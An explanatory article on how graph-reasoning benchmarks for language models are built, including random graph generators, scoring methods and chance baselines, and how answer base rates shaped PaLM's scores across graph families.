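# Testing language models on graph problems: how the tests are built, what models get right, and what it shows about reasoning

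## What is a graph-reasoning test for a language model?

In mathematics, a graph is a set of items, called nodes, with links, called edges, between some pairs of them. A railway map is a graph whose nodes are stations, and a circle of acquaintances is a graph whose nodes are people. A graph-reasoning test gives a language model (a program like ChatGPT that has learned to continue a passage from a large amount of text) a written description of a graph and a question about it. The test then compares the model's reply with an answer computed by an ordinary algorithm.

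Large collections of these tests date from 2023. By then, people were using language models for tasks that involve an implicit graph, such as planning a robot's movements or answering a question by linking several facts. *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the models could handle a graph that was described explicitly. Researchers sometimes call a test of this kind a probe. In the study of neural networks, "probe" can also mean a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Here it always means a test of behaviour, which gives the model text and evaluates only its written reply.

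### The vocabulary, on one small graph

Take a graph with six nodes, numbered 0 to 5, and five edges: 0-1, 0-2, 1-2, 2-3 and 4-5. The edges have no direction, so 0-1 and 1-0 are the same edge. (In a directed graph each edge runs one way only, and in a weighted graph each edge carries a number, such as a distance.)

Two nodes with an edge between them are neighbours, and a node's degree is the number of neighbours it has. Node 2 has the neighbours 0, 1 and 3, so its degree is 3. A path is a chain of edges leading from one node to another, such as 0-1-2-3. The shortest path from 0 to 3 is 0-2-3, which has a length of 2 edges, since no single edge joins the two nodes. A cycle is a path that returns to its starting node without using any edge twice, such as 0-1-2-0. Two nodes are connected if any path leads from one to the other. Nodes 0 and 3 are connected, but 0 and 4 are not, because the graph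 has two separate pieces, {0, 1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, with no edge between them.

The standard way to find shortest paths is breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a start node, one distance at a time. The same search also shows which nodes can be reached at all. Starting from node 0, it first finds the neighbours of 0, which are 1 and 2, and gives them distance 1. It then checks the neighbours of 1, which adds nothing new, and the neighbours of 2, where it finds node 3 and gives it distance 2. Node 3 has no new neighbours, so the search stops. It never reached node 4 or 5, which proves that no path from 0 to either of them exists.

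### How researchers build a test item

The tester first samples a graph. The simplest method, which Wang and colleagues used for their 2023 benchmark, is to choose a number of nodes *n* and a probability *p*, then add an edge between each pair of nodes with probability *p*. Six nodes make 15 pairs, so *p* = 1/3 gives five edges on average. Other methods produce graphs with quite different shapes.

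The tester then often edits or filters the sample to suit the question. For example, many random graphs have no Hamilton path, which is a path that visits every node exactly once. When the task was to find one, Wang and colleagues kept only graphs that had a Hamilton path.

Next the tester writes the graph out as text and adds a question and an instruction about the form of the answer. For the six-node graph a complete prompt could read:

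> Here is an undirected graph. Nodes: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Edges: (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 2), (2, 3), (4, 5).
> What is the degree of node 2?
> Put your final answer alone on the last line.

The middle line is a slot. Any question about the same graph can go into it, and a program works out the answer:

| Question | Correct answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What is the degree of node 2? | 3 | its neighbours are 0, 1 and 3 |
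| Does the graph contain a cycle? | Yes | 0-1-2-0 |
| Is there a path from node 0 to node 3? | Yes | 0-2-3 is the shortest |
| Is there a path from node 0 to node 4? | No | they lie in separate pieces |
| Which other nodes are not neighbours of node 3? | 0, 1, 4, 5 | its only neighbour is 2 |

A program can find all of these answers without a human judge. It can use breadth-first search for the two path questions and count edges to check for a cycle. A graph without cycles has as many edges as it has nodes minus separate pieces. Here that would be 6 − 2 = 4, but this graph has five edges, so it has a cycle. Testers rarely write such routines themselves. In *Talk Like a Graph*, Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023) used NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs, to generate random graphs and find the answers.

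The last step, scoring the reply, has enough complications to need a discussion of its own further on.

### The two benchmarks of 2023 and their successors

Wang and colleagues named their benchmark NLGraph. It has eight tasks on graphs of 5 to 35 nodes. Three are familiar from the example: connectivity, cycle and shortest path (on weighted graphs). The others are harder to do in one's head:

- topological sort, which means putting the nodes of a directed graph in an order that respects every arrow
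- maximum flow, or how much can pass from a source to a sink through edges of limited capacity
- bipartite matching, where the nodes form two groups and the aim is to pair off as many as possible across the divide
- Hamilton path
- simulating a graph neural network, in which each node repeatedly replaces its numbers with the sum of its neighbours' numbers

The standard version contains 5,902 problems and the extended version 29,370.

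By contrast, GraphQA, the benchmark that Fatemi and colleagues built, tests only basic tasks, on graphs of 5 to 20 nodes. The seven tasks are checking whether a given edge exists, giving a node's degree, counting the nodes, counting the edges, listing a node's "connected nodes", listing its "disconnected nodes", and checking for a cycle. Fatemi and colleagues regard these as the building blocks of harder tasks, since tracing a shortest path, for example, requires finding a node's neighbours.

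GraphQA and NLGraph define "connected" differently. In GraphQA, a node's connected nodes are its neighbours, while in NLGraph, two nodes are connected if a path exists between them. On the six-node graph, nodes 0 and 3 are connected by NLGraph's definition, yet 0 belongs on GraphQA's list of nodes *disconnected* from 3. A high score on one of these tasks is therefore little evidence of ability on the other, because listing neighbours takes one pass through the edge list, while checking connectivity may take a search of many steps.

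Later benchmarks have added tasks, enlarged the graphs or changed where the graphs come from. *G1* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced Erdős, a data set of 50 tasks built from pieces of real networks. *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (2025) introduced GraphAlgorithm, which draws its 239 problems from programming contests. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduced GrAlgoBench, which has only nine tasks but uses graphs of up to 160 nodes. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduced GraphGym, which uses graphs of up to 10,000 nodes. Most GraphGym tasks also chain together two to four simpler ones. The figures for GraphInstruct, GraphArena and GraphOmni come from the same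 paper's survey of earlier work.

| Benchmark | Year | Tasks | Nodes per graph | Source of the graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphInstruct | 2024 | 21 | 5–35 | random generators |
| GraphArena | 2024 | 10 | 4–50 | real networks |
| GraphOmni | 2025 | 6 | 5–30 | random generators |
| Erdős | 2025 | 50 | 5–35 | real networks |
| GraphAlgorithm | 2025 | 239 | about 10 | contest test cases |
| GrAlgoBench | 2026 | 9 | 8–160 | real networks |
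| GraphGym | 2026 | 202 | 10–10,000 | generated for each task |

### Why generate the graphs?

Graph tests are appealing largely because they make it harder for a model to rely on memorized answers. Questions from well-known mathematics and coding benchmarks have leaked into training data, so a good score on them may reflect memory. A graph test can generate a new random graph for each question. Six labelled nodes allow 2^15 = 32,768 different graphs, and twenty allow 2^190, a 58-digit number. The training data includes the standard algorithms, which appear in textbooks, but not the particular graph in the question.

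Generating graphs also lets a tester set the difficulty. A graph with more nodes gives the model more to keep track of, and in NLGraph's shortest-path task, Wang and colleagues also set a minimum number of nodes on the correct path. Larger graphs make the prompt longer too. For GraphGym, Wang and colleagues estimate that a sparse graph takes up roughly 200 tokens (the word fragments that models read) at 10 nodes and 117,000 at 10,000 nodes, whereas a problem in MATH, a popular mathematics benchmark, averages 67 tokens. This makes graphs useful for testing how well models reason over long inputs, and OpenAI used its own data set, GraphWalks, to test GPT-5 this way. But a bigger graph is harder in two ways, because the model has more steps to carry out and more text to read.

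Answers to graph problems are also easier to check than mathematical ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that a mathematical answer can take many equivalent forms, while the answer to a graph problem is usually a whole number or a list of nodes. But the answer key can be wrong if the program that produced it has errors. A language model wrote the solvers for GraphGym, and about a fifth of them contained errors until human annotators tested them and had them corrected.

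Some tests use fragments of real networks instead of random graphs. Erdős does so because, Guo and colleagues argue, random graphs are often far from the graphs people meet in practice. GrAlgoBench also uses fragments of real networks, and keeps the real names of authors, streets or Wikipedia articles. *GraphWalk* (2026), which is unrelated to OpenAI's similarly named data set, uses random graphs with meaningless labels, on the grounds that a model can answer many questions about real entities from remembered facts. This problem seems most serious for questions about single links, since a model hardly needs the edge list to guess that Paris is linked to France. It is less serious for questions such as how many nodes lie within three steps of Paris in one sampled fragment, because training text is unlikely to contain that number.

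### Prompts and models

A model's score on the same item can change with the rest of the prompt. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets only the task. In few-shot prompting, the prompt also includes a few solved examples, such as the four used for NLGraph's connectivity and cycle tasks. Chain-of-thought prompting uses examples that show the intermediate steps, so that the model writes out its steps before it answers. A zero-shot variant just adds "Let's think step by step." Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, even without such a prompt.

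A tester must also decide whether the model may write and run code. A model allowed to do so can use a graph library for the search, and the test then measures something closer to programming. Zhang and colleagues left code out of their main evaluation for that reason.

### Scoring, and what a guess would score

The simplest way to score a reply is exact match, which counts it as right only if it equals the stored answer. This works for questions with one correct answer, such as the degree of node 2. Other tasks have several valid answers, such as finding a path from 0 to 3 when 0-2-3 and 0-1-2-3 are both paths. For these, the tester writes a program that checks the reply itself, for instance by confirming that every edge on a proposed Hamilton path exists and that each node appears exactly once.

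Partial credit gives nearly correct answers a higher score than badly wrong ones. For shortest paths, NLGraph gives a score of 1/*r* to a valid path that ranks *r*-th in length, starting from the shortest. If every edge in the six-node graph has length 1, the reply 0-1-2-3 ranks second and scores 1/2. For answers that are sets of nodes, Guo and colleagues use the Jaccard index, which is the number of nodes shared by the reply and the true answer divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a model lists 0, 1 and 4 as the nodes that are not neighbours of 3. The reply includes three of the four correct nodes and no incorrect ones, so it scores 3/4, compared with 0 under exact match.

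Two further measures apply when the tester samples several replies to the same question. Pass@k counts an item as solved if any of the *k* replies is right, while cons@k counts it as solved only if the most common answer is right. Suppose eight replies about the degree of node 2 contain four 2s, three 3s and a 4. The item passes under pass@8 because one of the answers is right, but fails under cons@8 because the most common answer, 2, is wrong. The two scores can differ widely. On GrAlgoBench graphs of 51 to 80 nodes, Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, averaged 0.58 on pass@k and 0.27 on cons@k. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight replies from most models but only four from the more expensive ones, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing pass@k between those two groups is therefore not quite fair, because one group had twice as many tries.

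All these scores should be compared with the score from random guessing. Guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right on average, and under pass@8 it would "solve" 99.6% of them (1 − 1/2^8), which makes pass@k nearly useless for such questions. Partial credit also raises the score from guessing. On the easier shortest-path problems in NLGraph, picking a valid path at random scores 6% by exact match and almost 15% with partial credit.

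A second baseline, besides random guessing, is the score a model would get by giving the same answer every time. In NLGraph, Wang and colleagues balanced the yes/no tasks so that this score would be 50%. Without examples, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored exactly 50.00% on the cycle task at all three levels of difficulty, the same as a model that repeated one answer. Even with balanced answers, a model could beat chance on this task by answering yes for graphs with more edges, because Wang and colleagues made the "yes" graphs by adding edges to graphs without cycles.

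GraphQA's yes-or-no questions are unbalanced. In its first experiment, the right answer was "no" for 53.96% of the questions about whether an edge exists and "yes" for 81.96% of those about cycles. Google's PaLM 62B, given no examples, averaged 76% on the cycle questions, about six points below what it would have scored by always answering "yes". "Yes" was so often correct because of how the graphs were made. A random graph with more than a few edges almost always contains a cycle, while a graph whose nodes form a single line never does.

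## What kinds of graphs do the standard generators produce?

Always answering "yes" to GraphQA's cycle question scores 82% because most of the graphs in the test contain a cycle. Scores can therefore depend on how a test's graphs are made, and most tests use a few standard generators. A generator is a procedure that takes a few settings, such as the number of nodes, and returns a graph, usually a different one each time. The graphs from one generator form a graph family. Researchers invented the main generators in the twentieth century to study networks such as friendships or the web.

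### Erdős–Rényi graphs

The simplest generator, which NLGraph uses, gives every pair of nodes the same probability *p* of an edge. NetworkX, the Python library behind GraphQA, makes a separate random draw for each of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. This is usually called the Erdős–Rényi model, after Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, who published "On Random Graphs" in 1959, but it comes from Edgar Gilbert's paper of the same year. Erdős and Rényi fixed the number of edges and chose at random among all graphs with that many. *GraphOmni* (Xu, Jian and colleagues, 2025) uses both versions and counts them as separate families.

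The expected number of edges is *pn*(*n* − 1)/2. Each node has *n* − 1 possible neighbours and gains each one with probability *p*, so its degree follows a binomial distribution:

P(degree = *k*) = C(*n* − 1, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1 − *k*)

Here C(*n* − 1, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* neighbours from *n* − 1 candidates. The average degree is *p*(*n* − 1), and most nodes have a degree close to that.

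Whether the graph forms a single piece depends sharply on *p*. A given node has no neighbours with probability (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), so the expected number of isolated nodes is *n*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), or roughly *n*·e^(−*pn*). This falls to 1 when *p* = ln(*n*)/*n*. As *p* increases in a large graph, isolated nodes are usually the last pieces to join the rest, so the graph almost certainly has several pieces when *p* is clearly below ln(*n*)/*n* and only one when *p* is clearly above it. The threshold is about 0.15 for 20 nodes and 0.32 for 5 nodes, though in graphs this small the change is gradual.

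### Barabási–Albert graphs, and other "scale-free" graphs

The model that Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed in *Science* in 1999 grows a graph one node at a time. The NetworkX version starts from a star, in which one central node has an edge to each of *m* others. It then adds the remaining *n* − *m* − 1 nodes in turn, connecting each to *m* different existing nodes. It picks these at random from a list in which each node appears once for every edge it has, so each draw is twice as likely to pick a node with six edges as a node with three. Runestone Academy's *Barabási-Albert Model*, a textbook chapter, calls this a "rich get richer" effect.

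The values of *n* and *m* determine the number of edges. The star has *m* edges and each later node adds *m* more, which makes *m* + *m*(*n* − *m* − 1) = *m*(*n* − *m*). The graph is always connected, because every new node attaches to existing nodes. With *m* = 1 it has *n* − 1 edges and is a tree, meaning a connected graph without cycles. With *m* of 2 or more, the first node to join the star creates a cycle, because it links nodes that already had a path between them. So *m* alone determines whether the graph has a cycle, unless the graph is no larger than the initial star.

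The weighting produces hubs, which are nodes with far more neighbours than most. In a large BA graph, the share of nodes with degree *k* falls roughly as 1/*k*³, so doubling the degree divides the share by about eight. This is a power law, and researchers call networks with power-law degrees scale-free. The binomial distribution of an ER graph falls much faster at high degrees, so large ER graphs have no comparable hubs.

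GraphQA has a "scale-free networks" family in addition to its BA family. Fatemi and colleagues cite Barabási and Albert for both and do not name the function they used. They may have used the separate scale-free generator in NetworkX, which follows a 2003 paper by Béla Bollobás and three co-authors. This generator starts from three nodes in a directed cycle and adds one edge per step. By default, the edge joins two existing nodes with probability 0.54, runs from a new node to an existing one with probability 0.41, and runs from an existing node to a new one with probability 0.05. In all three cases, nodes with many edges are more likely to receive another.

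The generator adds a new node in 46% of its steps, so it adds slightly more than two edges per node. An example in the documentation of CFPQ_Data, a collection of graphs for testing database queries, has 42 nodes and 81 edges. Some of these edges can duplicate others, so an undirected version would have fewer. GraphOmni's scale-free generator instead creates all the nodes at once and then adds edges that favour high-degree nodes, and the resulting graph can be disconnected. Scores on "scale-free graphs" from two benchmarks may therefore come from quite different graphs.

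### Stochastic block models

A stochastic block model (SBM) produces groups. The tester first assigns each node to a group and then fills in a matrix with the probability of an edge for every combination of groups. For two groups it might be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| **Group B** | 0.02 | 0.6 |

Two members of group A have an edge with probability 0.6, and a member of A and a member of B have one with probability 0.02. Each pair gets its own random draw, as in an ER graph. With *g* groups of *s* nodes each, the expected number of edges is

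*g* · *s*(*s* − 1)/2 · *p*_in + *g*(*g* − 1)/2 · *s*² · *p*_out

where *p*_in is the probability within a group and *p*_out the probability between groups. Paul Holland, Kathryn Laskey and Samuel Leinhardt introduced the model in 1983 to describe social networks.

If all the probabilities in the matrix are equal, the groups make no difference and the graph is an ER graph. If *p*_out is zero, every group is cut off from the others. Wang and colleagues built 120 connectivity questions for NLGraph on graphs of this kind, with an edge probability of 0.7 or 1.0 inside each group.

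### Paths, stars and complete graphs

GraphQA also includes three fixed shapes, each fully determined by the number of nodes, *n*. A path graph is a single line of nodes with *n* − 1 edges. A star has the same number of edges, all attached to one central node. A complete graph has an edge between every pair of nodes, for a total of *n*(*n* − 1)/2. If the nodes are numbered in order, there are only 16 different path graphs with 5 to 20 nodes, so a sample of 100 must contain repeats. The variation comes mainly from the question, such as which node's degree the model must give.

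### One comparison on 20 nodes

Graphs from different generators can have nearly the same number of nodes and edges and still differ in other ways. With 20 nodes there are 190 pairs, so an ER graph with *p* = 0.3 has 0.3 × 190 = 57 edges on average, and usually between 45 and 70. A BA graph with *m* = 3 always has 3 × 17 = 51. An SBM graph with two groups of 10 and the matrix above has 90 pairs within groups and 100 between them, so it has 54 + 2 = 56 edges on average. The table also includes the fixed shapes. The highest degree and average distance of the BA graph are rough estimates.

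| Graph on 20 nodes | Edges | Average degree | Typical highest degree | Average distance between nodes | Chance of more than one piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER, *p* = 0.3 | about 57 | 5.7 | 9 or 10 | 1.8 | 2% |
| BA, *m* = 3 | 51 | 5.1 | 11 or 12 | 1.9 | 0 |
| SBM, two groups | about 56 | 5.6 | 8 or 9 | 2.3 if connected | 14% |
| Path | 19 | 1.9 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Star | 19 | 1.9 | 19 | 1.9 | 0 |
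| Complete | 190 | 19 | 19 | 1 | 0 |

The ER and BA graphs are rather similar. A BA graph has a somewhat larger hub, and perhaps a third of its nodes have the minimum of three neighbours. But no node can have more than 19 neighbours, so the degrees span too narrow a range to show much of a power law. The clearest difference is that a BA graph is always connected. An ER graph has 20 × 0.7^19 ≈ 0.02 isolated nodes on average, so about one ER graph in fifty is disconnected.

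The SBM graph stands out more. The probability that no edge joins its two groups is 0.98^100, or about 13%, and the occasional isolated node raises the chance of a disconnected graph to about 14%. When edges do join the groups, there are usually only a few, and every path between the groups has to use one of them. Two nodes in different groups are then about 3 edges apart on average, compared with 1.4 for two nodes in the same group.

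Hubs can have more neighbours in larger graphs, but the graphs being compared may also differ in density. Xu and colleagues generated 1,000 BA and 1,000 ER graphs with 30 nodes each. The highest degree averaged 19.3 in the BA graphs and 10.4 in the ER graphs, and the average distance was 1.76 and 2.07 respectively. They take these figures as evidence that the two families have different structures. However, some of the gap comes from the number of edges. An average distance of 1.76 requires at least 24% of all pairs to be neighbours, or more than 100 edges, because every other pair is at least 2 apart. The ER graphs probably had fewer than 90 edges. Xu and colleagues report a clustering coefficient of 0.199 for them, which is the chance that two neighbours of a node are also neighbours of each other. In an ER graph this chance equals the edge probability *p*, and *p* = 0.2 gives 87 edges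 on average for 30 nodes.

### What the generator decides before any model is tested

The choice of generator affects the base rate of each answer. When a test asks whether two randomly chosen nodes share an edge, "yes" is right for 27% to 30% of pairs in all three random graphs on 20 nodes. When it asks whether a path connects the two nodes, "yes" is right for 100% of pairs in the BA graph, 99.8% in the ER graph and 93% in the SBM graph. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore score 93% or higher on the path question without finding any paths.

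Testers sometimes leave out a family because all its graphs would have the same answer. Xu and colleagues drop BA graphs from their connectivity task because these are always connected, and BA forests, a variant without cycles, from their cycle task. Even so, always answering "yes" to their connectivity questions would score between 66% and 71%, depending on the difficulty level.

Test builders can also rebalance the answers, but this changes the graphs. In GraphOmni's hard shortest-path questions, the ER graphs with an edge probability between 0 and 1 average 165 edges. In its hard cycle questions, graphs from the same generator with about as many nodes average 71 edges. This is probably because a cycle test needs some graphs without cycles, and only sparse graphs lack them. "ER graph" in a table of results can therefore refer to quite different samples from one task to the next.

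The generator also determines how much text the model must read. If the prompt lists every edge once, the three random graphs need 51 to 57 entries, a path needs 19 and a complete graph needs 190. A lower score on complete graphs could therefore come from the length of the list rather than the graph's shape.

Finally, the distances in the graph limit how deep a search has to go. In the ER graph, 87% of pairs are either neighbours or share a neighbour, so a breadth-first search usually ends within two steps, and a model can often find the answer by comparing two lists of neighbours. In the path graph, two nodes are 7 edges apart on average and can be as many as 19 apart. Making an ER graph bigger adds little depth, which matters for judging the more recent results.

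### The settings in NLGraph

Wang and colleagues generated all the NLGraph graphs with an Erdős–Rényi-type generator, using the following numbers of nodes and edge probabilities. Only some tasks have a medium difficulty level.

| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 5–10 nodes; *p* = 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 | 11–25; 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 | 26–35; 0.3, 0.7 |
| Topological sort | 5–10; 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 11–25; 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 26–35; 0.3, 0.5 |
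| Shortest path | 5–10; 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | | 11–20; 0.2, 0.25 |
| Maximum flow | 5–10; 0.2, 0.3 | | 11–20; 0.25 |
| Bipartite matching | 6–20; 0.3–0.7 | | 17–33; 0.2–0.6 |
| Hamilton path | 5–10; 0.4, 0.6 | | 11–20; 0.4, 0.6 |
| Graph neural network | 5–8; 0.4 | | 9–15; 0.2 |

The cycle task uses the same sizes as connectivity. Its settings give a number from 1 to 4 instead of *p*, which is presumably how many edges Wang and colleagues added to create a cycle.

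In the shortest-path task, the hard graphs have more nodes than the easy ones but a much lower *p*. A hard graph with 20 nodes and *p* = 0.2 has 38 edges on average, and an easy one with 10 nodes and *p* = 0.9 has about 40. The prompts can therefore be equally long, and the hard questions differ mainly in having more nodes and fewer shortcuts between them.

Half of the connectivity questions have the answer "no", yet ER graphs with these values of *p* are almost always connected. With 26 nodes and *p* = 0.3, only about one graph in 300 has an isolated node, and with *p* = 1.0 every pair of nodes is joined directly. Wang and colleagues must have edited the graphs or put them together from separate pieces, and they do mention edits tailored to each task. The graph in one of their sample questions fits this explanation. It has 14 nodes, 12 of which share 45 edges, or 68% of the possible number,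 while the other two are joined only to each other. The chance that a plain ER graph with *p* = 0.7 would leave two nodes cut off like this is less than one in a billion. Its structure is closer to that of an SBM with no edges between its groups.

In a graph made of a few dense pieces, two nodes in the same piece are usually one or two steps apart, and two nodes in different pieces share no neighbours. A model could therefore get most answers right by looking for a shared neighbour, which affects what the task measures.

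### The settings in GraphQA

Fatemi and colleagues generated 2,300 graphs: 500 from each of four random models (ER, BA, SBM and scale-free) and 100 each of paths, stars and complete graphs. For the ER graphs they drew *p* at random from the range 0 to 1, and for the SBM graphs they drew the number of groups from 2 to 10. Their description doesn't include the value of *m* for the BA graphs or the edge probabilities for the SBM graphs.

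When *p* is drawn evenly from 0 to 1, every possible number of edges is equally likely. A 20-node graph is as likely to have 3 edges as 95 or 190. This explains the base rates in GraphQA's first experiment, which used only ER graphs. On average, half of all pairs of nodes have an edge, so "no" should be the right answer to about 50% of questions about whether an edge exists. The actual figure was 54%. A graph with at least as many edges as nodes must contain a cycle. If all sizes from 5 to 20 nodes are equally common, that rule alone guarantees a cycle in 79% of the graphs, and some sparser graphs have cycles too. The actual figure was 82%.

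The same arithmetic contradicts Fatemi and colleagues' remark that ER graphs tend to be sparse, with a small average degree, while BA graphs tend to be dense. With *p* drawn evenly from 0 to 1, an ER graph on 20 nodes has 95 edges on average, half of the possible 190. A BA graph from NetworkX has *m*(20 − *m*) edges, which is at most 100, when *m* = 10. If *m* were equally likely to take any value from 1 to 19, the average would be 70. So the BA graphs could at best have been slightly denser than the ER graphs, and for most values of *m* they would have been sparser. BA graphs are also sparser in GraphOmni's medium-difficulty questions about the order of a breadth-first search, where Xu and colleagues report an average of 23 edges for BA graphs and 50 for ER graphs with the same range of *p*, at about 14 nodes each.

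The density of ER and BA graphs depends on the parameters chosen. In an ER graph, *p* sets the density. A BA graph with a fixed *m* becomes sparser as it grows, because the number of edges rises in proportion to *n* while the number of node pairs rises in proportion to *n*².

The range for the SBM graphs also makes GraphQA's average score for the family difficult to interpret, because some of the graphs probably had clear groups and others had hardly any. A 5-node graph cannot fill ten groups. A 20-node graph with ten equal groups has two nodes in each, so only 10 of its 190 pairs lie within a group, and the graph looks almost exactly like an ER graph whatever the probabilities were.

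### Random graphs and real networks

Each of these models reproduces some features of real networks and omits many others. ER graphs have short paths between most nodes, as many social networks do, but they have neither hubs nor clusters. In an ER graph of a million people with an average of 100 friends, *p* is about 0.0001, so two friends of the same person know each other about once in 10,000 cases. Among real people this is far more common. BA graphs have hubs but no groups, and in large BA graphs two neighbours of a node are rarely linked to each other. They also lack the isolated nodes and separate pieces that real networks often have. SBM graphs have groups, but in the basic model each group is an ER graph and so has no hubs. Paths, stars and complete graphs are hardly models of real networks, but they are useful as extreme cases because the tester knows exactly what is difficult about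 them.

Partly because of these gaps, Guo and colleagues (Erdős) and Zhang and colleagues (GrAlgoBench) sampled pieces of real networks instead. A fragment of a road map or a citation network can combine hubs, clusters and long chains in a way that no single standard generator does.

Xu and colleagues argue for keeping to synthetic graphs. They say that public collections of real networks lean towards social and web data, that many of the graphs have similar densities, and that real graphs may have appeared in a model's training data. As a check, they tested models on graphs from two real data sets, one of social interactions and one of molecules. Nearly all of these graphs were connected and contained a cycle, so "yes" was almost always the right answer to both yes/no tasks. They report that the models ranked in the same order as on synthetic graphs.

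Graphs taken from real data also depend on how they were made, because someone has to decide how to cut a small fragment out of a large network. Collecting nodes outward from a starting point always gives a connected graph. Picking 20 nodes at random from a network of a million would usually give 20 nodes with no edges between them.

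## Does the kind of graph change the score, and why?

A model's score on the same task can differ by more than 80 percentage points between graph families. Most of the largest gaps come from differences in how often "yes" is the right answer or in how many edges the graphs have. The effect of the graph's shape alone seems much smaller, and few studies isolate it.

### PaLM on seven graph families

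Fatemi and colleagues made the first broad comparison in 2023, using PaLM 62B, a model now mainly of historical interest. They tested it on six GraphQA tasks with all seven graph families, once without examples and once with chain-of-thought examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the tasks.

| Family | Cycle: no examples | Cycle: examples | Edge exists: no examples | Edge exists: examples | Neighbours: no examples | Neighbours: examples |
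|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 76.3 | 61.2 | 45.1 | 41.2 | 14.9 | 12.8 |
| BA | 72.0 | 58.5 | 50.2 | 40.0 | 20.1 | 20.8 |
| SBM | 86.5 | 65.8 | 45.0 | 40.3 | 13.8 | 13.0 |
| Scale-free | 90.0 | 66.0 | 57.6 | 40.2 | 38.1 | 43.2 |
| Star | 8.1 | 21.3 | 58.0 | 40.3 | 61.7 | 68.6 |
| Path | 5.9 | 19.7 | 60.9 | 42.0 | 26.6 | 27.6 |
| Complete | 91.7 | 69.3 | 19.8 | 39.6 | 13.3 | 14.6 |

PaLM's cycle-detection scores varied widely with the kind of graph, apparently because it usually answered that there was a cycle, whatever the graph. Paths and stars never contain a cycle, and without examples in the prompt PaLM got 94.1% of the paths and 91.9% of the stars wrong, presumably by giving that answer. It gave the same answer for 91.7% of complete graphs, which always contain a cycle. Fatemi and colleagues also attribute the gap to a strong prior that graphs have cycles.

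The same habit accounts for the scores on random graphs. Suppose a model answers "cycle" 92% of the time, whatever the graph. If a share *c* of the graphs in a family have a cycle, its accuracy is

0.92 · *c* + 0.08 · (1 − *c*)

About 82% of GraphQA's ER graphs had a cycle, which gives a predicted score of 77%. PaLM scored 76.3%. If the scale-free graphs came from the NetworkX generator that starts with a cycle, all of them have one, and the predicted score is 92%. The actual score was 90.0%. The prediction would match the BA score if about a quarter of the BA graphs were trees, which have no cycles.

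With examples, PaLM's score on paths rose from 5.9% to 19.7%. Fatemi and colleagues credit this to the examples, which included graphs with and without cycles. But the score on complete graphs fell from 91.7% to 69.3%, and the average of the two fell from 48.8% to 44.5%, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. The examples made PaLM answer "no" more often but didn't make it better at distinguishing paths from complete graphs.

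If every wrong answer on a path was "cycle", PaLM gave that answer for 80% of paths but only 69% of complete graphs. However, some replies probably contained no usable answer and so counted as wrong in every family. If these made up 11% of the total, PaLM answered "cycle" 69% of the time and "no cycle" 20% of the time on both paths and complete graphs. At those rates it would score 60% on ER graphs, close to the actual 61.2%.

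A model that tends to give the opposite answer would show the opposite gap. Flan-PaLM 2 XXS, a small model that Google had tuned to follow instructions, averaged 20.8% on the cycle questions for ER graphs without examples, close to the 18% it would have scored by always answering "no". With examples it averaged 82.6%, close to the 82% it would have scored by always answering "yes". If it answered the same way on paths, it would have scored close to 100% without examples and close to 0% with them.

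### The edge question

When asked whether an edge exists, PaLM instead tended to answer "no". On complete graphs "yes" is always right, but without examples in the prompt PaLM gave that answer only 19.8% of the time. In a path or star with *n* nodes, a randomly chosen pair of nodes shares an edge with probability 2/*n*. For graphs of 5 to 20 nodes, that probability averages 19%. Always answering "no" would therefore score 81% on paths and stars, well above PaLM's 60.9% and 58.0%.

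When the prompt included examples, the differences between graph families almost disappeared, with all seven scores between 39.6% and 42.0%. The share of questions whose correct answer was "yes" still ranged from about 19% on paths to 100% on complete graphs. A model would score this evenly if it answered "yes" and "no" about equally often regardless of the graph and gave some unusable replies. PaLM's average over all families fell from 49.1% to 40.4%, so it had not become better at finding edges.

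### Do extra edges distract the model?

Fatemi and colleagues offer a second explanation for the gaps, which is that irrelevant edges in the prompt may distract the model. A question about one node depends only on the edges that include it. They note that when PaLM had to count nodes, give a node's degree or list its neighbours, it scored highest on stars and paths, which have few edges. Complete graphs, which have the most edges, had some of the lowest scores.

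The claim about stars and paths holds for counting nodes but only partly for finding a node's degree and listing its neighbours. Without examples, PaLM gave the right degree for 14.8% of nodes in paths, compared with 18.0% in BA graphs and 23.1% in scale-free graphs. It also listed neighbours correctly more often in scale-free graphs than in paths.

When asked to list a node's neighbours, PaLM scored 61.7% on stars and 26.6% on paths. The questions about stars are easier because about 91% of a star's nodes have only one neighbour, the centre, which appears in every edge. In a path, about 81% of the nodes have two neighbours. Distraction from extra edges cannot explain the gap, because stars and paths of the same size have the same number of edges.

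Counting nodes is a better test of whether extra edges distract the model. The graphs in every family had 5 to 20 nodes, and each prompt began by listing all the nodes, so the model didn't need the edges to count them. Without examples, PaLM counted correctly for 32.8% of stars, 31.9% of paths and 20.7% of complete graphs. This supports the distraction explanation, although scale-free graphs had the lowest score, 19.9%. If they came from the NetworkX generator, they had only about two edges per node, far fewer than most complete graphs.

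### Examples from other families

In the first GraphQA experiment, both the solved examples and the questions used ER graphs. In the comparison of families, the examples came from a mixture of generators. The ER questions show how much this mattered:

| Task on ER graphs | ER examples | Mixed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Edge exists | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Node degree | 29.2 | 28.4 |
| Node count | 27.6 | 28.8 |
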